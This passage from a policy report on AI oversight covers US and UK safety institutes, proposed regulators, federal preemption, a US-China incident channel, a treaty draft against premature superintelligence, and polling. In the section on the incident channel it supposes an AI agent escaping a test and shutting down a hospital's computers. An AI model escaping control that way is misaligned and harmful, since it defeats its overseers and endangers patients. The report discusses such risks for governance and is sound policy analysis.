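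Kratsios told a House hearing that the centre needs more resources to attract people for "tours of duty". Short appointments bring in current knowledge, but someone on a two-year tour may soon be looking for work at the companies whose models they test. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping a permanent core of experts and barring people on short appointments from reviewing a likely future employer.

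### The British institute and the European office

The UK government set up its institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. It has no regulatory powers either, but its results are easier to see. According to Transformer, the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. These documents are an imperfect measure because developers choose what to include, but a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own model.

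The institute's technology chief, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre. These ties help its findings reach people with power, but they also expose it to pressure if a future prime minister wants different findings. Separately, developers could withdraw its access to their models at any time.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position of the existing bodies. Its weakness is that it belongs to the Commission, which also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States. The office's technical staff can build a case against an American developer, but the Commission decides whether to fine it. Outsiders should therefore track how many of its cases end in a decision, as well as how many requests for information it sends.

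### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its task is to coordinate the government's effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

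The government needed some coordination, since so many officials pursued conflicting approaches in June. But a group whose mission is to keep America ahead has a reason to discount evidence for slowing down. Ferguson also chairs an agency that can sue companies for deceiving consumers, including about safety, so he now helps both promote and police the industry.

Clayton expects working methods to emerge through dialogue, and cites the risk models that financial firms developed with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026). Financial regulators, however, can demand a firm's records and punish it for breaking the rules. The Force's announcement included no comparable powers, though Clayton said it would review existing law and discuss possible action by Congress.

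### A regulator modelled on FINRA

FINRA is a private body that polices American brokerage firms. The industry pays for it, and the SEC oversees it and must approve its rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI equivalent on 14 July. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint of the story, reports that AI companies and Wall Street would both help set the standards.

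Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. The body running the tests could pay market salaries and would not lose its budget if Congress changed its mind.

But such a body would depend on the companies it judged. FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that such a majority can still suffer "composition drift" as public members develop their own conflicts of interest. It recommends that industry money pay only for shared testing tools, and that people with no industry funding decide what counts as safe. It also points out that a body with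 early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

The SEC would also have difficulty overseeing the new body. It understands brokerage well enough to challenge FINRA, but it has no comparable expertise in frontier models. If it had to ask the new body's staff whether a proposed rule was strict enough, its approval would add little scrutiny. A department with its own testers would be a better overseer.

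*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that industry bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (Le360, 2026) reports that even this role would need a law, partly to protect the companies from accusations of collusion. The risk of collusion is real, because Hassabis also suggested that the body could start a coordinated slowdown. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of AI companies should not write the rules for everyone.

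### The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act

The June draft of the federal Great American AI Act would have given the main supervisory work to CAISI. It would have authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. It would also have let CAISI charge fees to IVOs and large developers, and pay technical experts more than the federal salary scale allows.

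The July bill gives the work to a new Under Secretary instead. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists no appropriation or hiring authority. The Under Secretary could charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate approval that the department's other under secretaries need. This would fill the post faster, but senators could not publicly question a candidate about ties to the industry.

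The new office would have 180 days to complete three sets of regulations, on:

- minimum requirements for safety frameworks
- the licensing and oversight of IVOs
- which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger further duties.

It would also have to set up two confidential reporting systems in the same period. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, everything would be due by 30 June. Suppose the Secretary took 60 days to find an Under Secretary and lend them some staff, and the public had 60 days to comment on the proposed rules. That would leave 60 days to draft all three sets of rules and respond to the comments. The White House also normally reviews significant regulations, which can take up to 90 days.

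The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require very large developers to retain an IVO within a year after the first IVO with room for a client is licensed. If the Under Secretary missed the deadline and never finished the licensing rules, that year would never start, so opponents could disable the law's most demanding part by denying one office funding. A drafter could prevent this by setting a fixed date for the first review and letting CAISI approve temporary assessors if the rules were late.

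The Under Secretary would also have limited power to act. Only the Attorney General or participating state attorneys general could sue for penalties. The Commerce Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order, but would not need their agreement. The Secretary could therefore stop a model that the experts thought safe, or leave one in use that they thought dangerous. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if the department had already published methods for making one, so the department could prevent that duty from applying by publishing none. Requiring the department to publish those methods would fix this.

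Money and regulatory powers ended up in separate bills partly because the sponsors divided their June draft into 11 bills for different committees, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, which would write the centre into law under another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation (House Science Committee, 2026). The centre would have testers and $20 million a year but no regulatory powers, which would go to the Under Secretary without a dedicated budget. Congress could fix this by combining the two bills, and in September Representative Obernolte hoped to merge the package before a vote. Congress would also have to provide the money in a separate spending law, because an authorisation only permits spending. Obernolte thinks CAISI will need close to $100 million a year.

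The November revision apparently does not solve the problem. According to Politico's account, relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would displace only weaker state laws, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. The roundup mentions no change to the Under Secretary's appointment, budget or staff. The office would have more to read and check, so it would need more money than under the July text.

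A levy on developers is one way to fund the supervisory body. If five companies split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.6% of the minimum AI spending for the top tier. Congress should set the levy by formula so that companies could not bargain over it or withhold it after an unwelcome finding.

### A new agency or an existing department

An existing department can start work sooner, because it already has lawyers, secure buildings and staff with security clearances. This is a strong reason for Congress to build on CAISI, given how fast the technology is changing. But an existing department also has other goals. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with holding back a profitable product. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and national security expertise,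 or to the State Department or the Pentagon.

Gottheimer and Lawler would use the National Security Agency, which already has the security clearances that Gottheimer says outside testers lack, according to MeriTalk. But an intelligence agency keeps most of its work secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had missed a danger or given in to pressure. It may also want to exploit the security flaws it finds.

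A new agency could have safety as its only mission, but it might take years to become effective. It would also be exposed to politics, since a president could appoint a hostile head or leave the post empty. It would be sensible to give CAISI a statute, money and legal access now, then make it a separate agency once it has enough staff. H.R. 9363 calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST.

### An institute or a regulator

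Developers may be more candid with a technical institute that cannot punish them. Engineers can show it a problem they only half understand without first asking a lawyer, and its staff can concentrate on testing. The British institute's findings suggest that this works as long as companies want to cooperate. But CAISI's experience in June shows that decision-makers can still ignore good technical work.

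A regulator can insist on access and force a response, but companies will prepare what they say to it more carefully. Its staff may also spend their time building legal cases instead of looking for new dangers.

American transport law combines the two approaches. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate airlines. The Transportation Department must respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any it refuses. An AI law could similarly let CAISI test models and publish recommendations, and require a separate regulator to respond, perhaps within two weeks because models change quickly. CAISI would need a legal right to access the models, since developers would cooperate less freely once its findings could lead to a penalty.

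### Signs of a failing supervisor

Outsiders can usually notice a weak supervisor before a disaster exposes it. They should look for these signs:

- The head's post stays vacant, or has only an acting occupant, for more than a few months.
- The body stops publishing and gives no reason.
- Other officials announce decisions about a model without releasing the body's assessment.
- Developers' release documents mention no problems that the body found.
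- Deadlines for regulations pass without even a draft.
- The body never refuses a licence, challenges a redaction or orders a second assessment.
- Its staff often leave for companies they have just reviewed.

CAISI showed each of the first four signs at some point in 2026. Several signs together are harder to excuse than one, which may have an innocent explanation. For example, a supervisor may have no refusals to report because every applicant was competent, or it may keep quiet about a flaw until the developer has fixed it.

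The FRONTIER Act would exempt the reports that IVOs give the government from freedom of information requests. The supervisor should therefore have to publish a few figures every three months, including how many models it tested, how many days it had with each before release, and how many of its recommendations developers followed. These figures would reveal no trade secrets, and a sudden drop would give Congress a reason to ask questions.

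## Dividing the work between states, nations and international bodies

Even a well-funded federal regulator would share oversight of AI with fifty states and with foreign governments whose companies train their own models. Whoever drafts the national rules has to decide what states may add to them and how to address dangers that no single country can control.

### Preemption as a floor or a ceiling

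Preemption occurs when a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. The national law can set a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more than it does, or a floor, which lets them demand more but not less.

Suppose a federal law requires developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not it hurts anyone. Three different state rules would then fare as follows:

| State rule | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
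|---|---|---|
| 15 days, only if someone is hurt | Displaced | Displaced |
| 24 hours, whether or not anyone is hurt | Displaced | Stands |
| 24 hours, only if someone is hurt | Displaced | Unclear |

The last rule requires faster reporting than the federal one but covers fewer incidents, so someone would have to decide whether it is "more protective". A federal law can avoid this question by displacing a state duty only where a company cannot obey both laws, which lawyers call conflict preemption. A developer can report an injury to a state within a day and to the federal government within three, so the state rule would stand.

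### From the executive order to the November revision

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress, through an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He was right about the law, because a president needs authority from Congress to displace a state statute.

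Pressure can weaken or block state laws even without that authority. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House wrote to a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

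In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, which it lacked the power to do itself. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) notes that the White House framework would preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" and that it opposed a new federal body to regulate AI. This could have removed state rules on frontier safety and put little in their place.

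The June draft of the Great American AI Act offered more in exchange. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use the models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but would preempt a California law on training-data summaries and part of another on watermarks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze, and Fiefia, one of the group, later said that three years is a very long time in AI.

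The FRONTIER Act of July narrowed the clause but made it permanent. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan named the same three state laws as the clause's targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the clause had no end date and would take effect immediately, while the market for independent verification would take years to set up. A drafter could close that gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

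Trahan's November revision would switch to "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would remain in force. That version has better political prospects for now. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Even if Congress passed a bill with floor preemption, Trump could veto it.

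### One national rule or state experiments

A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the whole country, including for people who never voted for its legislators. National officials can also read classified assessments and negotiate with other governments. These arguments for national regulation apply better to training than to uses such as hiring or policing, which happen in a particular place.

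Industry also argues that conflicting state rules are costly, and Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says they hurt small businesses most. The association's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It also concerns state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and their requirements are largely the same, so inconsistency between states is a much weaker objection to these laws than to AI law as a whole.

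The main argument for the states is that they have acted and Congress has not. Fiefia calls them "laboratories of democracy", and the description fits frontier AI, because the FRONTIER Act borrowed its safety frameworks from California and its annual audits resemble those in Illinois. State-by-state regulation is poorly suited to catastrophic risks, though, because a pathogen designed with a model in Texas would spread to other states. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that even Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states.

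That division makes sense once a federal law exists and someone enforces it. Until then, preemption would remove working state laws with only the promise of a federal replacement. States can also guard against the federal government losing interest. The June draft and the July bill both let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, an arrangement Trahan's office describes as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers".

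### What the international forums can do

No international body can inspect a frontier developer or order it to stop. The existing forums can do the following:

| Forum | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess evidence and warn governments | Demand evidence from developers or prescribe policy |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring all member states together each year | Make binding rules |
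| Network of national AI institutes | Compare test methods and run joint tests | Give its members access to a model |
| AI summits | Produce declarations and voluntary company promises | Enforce them |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Exchange views and warnings | Oblige either side to share a particular fact |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel on AI and the global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, and limited both to non-military AI. Their advantage is that almost every country has a seat at the UN. The international network of AI safety institutes has more technical skill but does not include China. Ten members launched it in November 2024, including the United States, Britain and the EU. An institute that finds a flaw can warn the others, but each still depends on its own arrangements with developers.

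The summits have produced the safety report and the companies' promises to write safety frameworks, but they have been less successful at keeping governments in agreement. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris one in February 2025. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the split as growing. According to Asia Times, China meanwhile formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

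### China's position and rules

China's leaders publicly support cooperation on AI safety. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the foreign ministry said China and the United States should work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the White House in September, President Xi Jinping said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, as Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports. These statements commit China to very little, but other governments can hold its leaders to them.

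Chinese law is stricter than American law on AI services offered to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require companies whose public services could sway opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Officials can inspect a service and ask about its training data. Much of this concerns political content, and providers must uphold "core socialist values".

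The measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, and the United States has a similar gap for internal models. A Chinese equivalent of the Hugging Face breach would therefore probably fall outside the measures, although other laws on computer security might apply. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which its standards and cybersecurity bodies revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks, but it is only guidance.

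### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the sentence each government published about the agreement. The two are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Neither defines an incident or specifies who would answer a call.

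The line's usefulness depends on those details. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a Shanghai hospital's computers. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American servers and call Washington. The Americans can help only if they can find out within hours whose agent it is, and no federal statute requires the developer to tell them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff.

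Beijing would also have to believe the answer, since a government could call a deliberate attack an accident. The two sides could agree in advance which logs to exchange as proof, but those logs might reveal how a company's models or defences work.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed an emergency line in a framework published on 7 October. She wants a secure channel "like the Soviet era red phone" for a serious incident or "system-control failure" that could threaten either country or international security, MeriTalk reports. Her proposal defines what should trigger a call more precisely than the September agreement does. Her framework would also require developers to report losses of control over autonomous agents, which would give American officials information to pass on.

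Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, and the United States had tightened its technology restrictions days before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety.

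Some specialists think US-China talks on AI should stay modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends exchanging technical practices and keeping export controls out of the talks. It also recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts, citing a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support alone "produces a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models and set thresholds. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

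### A treaty against premature superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most complete treaty draft. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote it article by article. They want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think nobody knows how to align it. People could keep using existing models under the agreement.

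The draft sets these limits on training compute, in operations:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Further training of an existing model could not exceed 10²³ operations. The upper limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the American legal threshold for a frontier model. By the usual rule of thumb, a fairly small model with 10 billion parameters would reach that upper limit after about 17 trillion training tokens.

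A limit on compute alone would soon lose its effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ would today. So the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models more capable, though the researchers admit that such a ban is "normally a bad idea".

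For **verification**, governments would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, power use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Working at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not realistically break the ban. But it could easily evade the approval rule, because it would pass 10²² operations in about two weeks.

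To enforce the research ban, officials would interview scientists and protect those who report violations. The researchers think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

The United States and China would run the treaty through a council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. This suits the two countries whose participation matters most, but it lets each of them block enforcement against itself.

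**States that stay outside** could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one pursued superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms control agreements. Such interference is the most dangerous part of the design, because a government whose data centre was targeted might treat it as an act of war.

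### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The draft borrows heavily from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It acknowledges that a precedent shows only that a mechanism is possible, not that it would work for AI.

| Point | Nuclear inspection | The AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make | Advanced chips, which few companies can make but many people already own |
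| Amount needed for danger | Roughly constant: the agency uses 8 kg of plutonium as its benchmark | Unknown, and falling as methods improve |
| Telling permitted from forbidden use | Enrichment and diversion leave physical traces | The same chips can run an old model or train a new one |
| Secrets | Inspectors can measure material without seeing a weapon's design | Inspectors see training code and data |
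| After one failure | A stolen bomb is one bomb | Anyone with a finished model's files can copy them |
| Who gives something up | Five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons | The leading countries must stop too |

The first row supports the comparison better than critics think. The most advanced chips are at least as hard to make as enriched uranium, and one company in Taiwan makes most of them. Taiwan is not an NPT member, but it accepts nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the United States. The researchers suggest copying that arrangement. The difficulty is the chips that companies have already bought.

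Most of the other rows count against the comparison. The last is probably the hardest politically, because the NPT required most countries to forgo nuclear weapons they did not have. The treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles are a better model, since both sides gave up weapons and checked each other's compliance.

The NPT has 191 parties, and experts generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left. The world has survived these failures because nuclear states can deter one another. Scher and colleagues think a single misaligned superintelligence could be as destructive as a nuclear war. If they are right, an AI treaty that was only as successful as the NPT would not be enough.

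### Whether states would cheat

Critics can argue that nobody could verify such a treaty, and that states would secretly break it because the winner would gain so much. Estimates of the chips and electricity needed give this some support. The chips for a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, and the site would use roughly 14 megawatts of electricity, as much as a large factory. Running at half its maximum speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than eight months. If methods kept improving threefold a year, about 1,100 chips could achieve the same result two years later.

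Supporters answer that the treaty does not depend on any one detection method. If supply records, power data, spying and whistleblowers each had an independent 40% chance of exposing the site within a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. They would not be fully independent, since a government careful enough to fool one would probably prepare for the others, but a government that cheated would still run a large risk of being caught. The research ban would also help by slowing the decline in the number of chips needed.

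Detecting a violation helps only if there is time to respond, and sanctions rarely change a government's mind within eight months. The researchers concede that a quick breakout is possible as long as the chips exist. If countries scrapped their AI chips and closed the factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of today's models.

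The incentive to cheat on the treaty depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence. A government that expects it to kill everyone has no reason to build it first. One that thinks it could control the system might see a secret project as a way to dominate the world, and would suspect its rivals of thinking the same. The treaty would be most stable if both governments shared the researchers' view of the danger. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that neither did, and Trump's comments since then suggest that he still does not.

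Waiting for that to change could make inspectors' work harder. The researchers thought their design would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but they warned that once AI could do much of AI research, inspectors would also have to control how people run existing models. METR's finding that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that this point is getting closer. Governments could now use the part of the researchers' plan that calls for a gradual start, with transparency and confidence-building first. An incident line with an agreed threshold, backed by a domestic reporting law in each country, would be useful even if no treaty followed.

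## How far there is agreement on what to do

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that humans should stay in control of AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure this. Xi Jinping and Sam Altman have said much the same. But people can agree with this slogan without changing anything they do, so it gives legislators little guidance.

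Agreement on a type of measure, such as outside testing, is worth more because it rules out some policies. But supporters of testing may disagree about whether it should be compulsory, who should do it and what should happen to a model that fails. They have to settle these questions to agree on a binding text. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have agreed on such texts for frontier safety, but Congress has not.

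### Who supports which measure

In this table, "for" means the group supports the measure as a legal requirement, unless otherwise noted in the cell. A question mark means the group's position is unknown.

| Group | Publish plans | Report incidents | Outside checks | Power to stop | Limits on pace | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed experts | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| US public | ? | ? | For | For an "off switch" | Most want slower progress | Depends on wording |
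| AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic for | OpenAI and Anthropic for | OpenAI and Anthropic for | Anthropic for, with limits; OpenAI against blocking releases | Amodei for; Zuckerberg prefers self-policing | Amodei against; others ? |
| Safety campaigners | For | ? | For | Implied by a ban | For | Many for, on superintelligence |
| Republican lawmakers | Some for | Some for | Some for | Some for | One for, in a draft | ? |
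| Democratic lawmakers | Many for | Many for | Many for | Many for | Split | Split |
| Trump administration | Opposed Utah's bill; federal duty ? | For, but no statute | Voluntary only | Has used export controls | Against | ? |
| Critics of AI regulation | Some for | Some for | Split on compulsion | Wary | Against, except short delays for testing | Doubtful |

The experts' row is blank because the large expert surveys were mainly about how dangerous AI is, and a researcher's view of the danger does not show which policy they prefer.

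Some other cells are based on the views of only a few people. The Republicans are mainly Jay Obernolte, Nathaniel Moran, Mike Lawler, Brett Guthrie and Celeste Maloy, and their views may not be typical of their party. One writer, Ben Lorica, represents the critics who accept some new rules.

The companies' row may also overstate agreement within the industry. Leading the Future is a network of political groups whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, it spent $1.95 million on advertisements attacking Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Public First Action, a group partly funded by Anthropic, backed a network that supported him, but he lost. OpenAI's June policy paper, by contrast, asks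 Congress to build on the common elements of state laws, including New York's. Brockman's donations are not company policy, but they are a reason to judge support for a type of measure by what happens when someone drafts a specific bill.

### What the public says

In the AP-NORC poll, which the Los Angeles Times published on 8 October, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting a legal limit, so these answers don't measure support for one.

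A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, included questions closer to policy. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States could do both only if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough to shrink without disappearing.

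The most detailed poll on measures comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours a cautious approach to AI. AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026 and made them choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
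| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required government review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

AIPI says it paired most options with their strongest objection, which is better than just asking people whether they favor safety. But the "no regulation" option made users responsible for all illegal activity. Few opponents of new rules would describe their position that way, since most expect existing law to apply to developers too. The 78% therefore probably overstates how well standards would do against a well-argued case for relying on current law.

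The poll's most quoted figure is even weaker evidence. AIPI found that 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but respondents were given an agree-or-disagree question with no rival option. The question also did not specify how the switch would work or who could use it, so the result shows support for the technical ability to stop models, not for giving government the power to do so.

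AIPI calls the differences between the parties negligible. On the off switch, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed. With only about 339 Republicans in the sample, that gap could be due to chance. But AIPI also claims that more than 65% of Republicans support every oversight measure tested, which is true only for a selected list. In the same results, 61% of Republicans preferred government-led standards and 49% supported coordinating standards with allies.

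Poll wording affects support for a ban more than support for other measures. In September Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. 68% were in favour, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% were against, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. In AIPI's poll, only 21% chose a temporary ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. Many voters apparently prefer almost any rule to none, but would choose a milder rule over a ban.

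Voters are much less sure who should write the rules. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, reported on 2 October in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), found that 74% wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or none that companies would develop it responsibly. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, 28% wanted the industry to oversee AI, 26% the states and 24% Congress.

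Only 16% of AIPI's respondents would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress does, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. A 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, which is compatible with letting states act in the meantime. Annenberg also found that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little about AI. Among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% agreed, which suggests that people can want more regulation without being pessimistic about AI.

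Earlier polls found similar attitudes. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of 1,001 people polled for AIPI in July 2023 preferred to slow AI down and 56% supported a federal agency. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of 1,118 Americans polled that September wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In an early 2025 AIPI poll for Transformer, reported in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% supported mandatory safety measures with government approval before release, and 7% preferred no regulation.

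AIPI's measure of concern has not risen. In 2023, 62% of its respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 56% in 2026, though its polling methods differed between the two years. Fox, however, found that 63% were extremely or very worried in December 2025, up 7 points from two years earlier. The larger change since 2023 is that politicians have begun to act on opinions many voters already held.

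### Whether support survives the costs

Most voters still support regulation when a pollster mentions China. In the Fox poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

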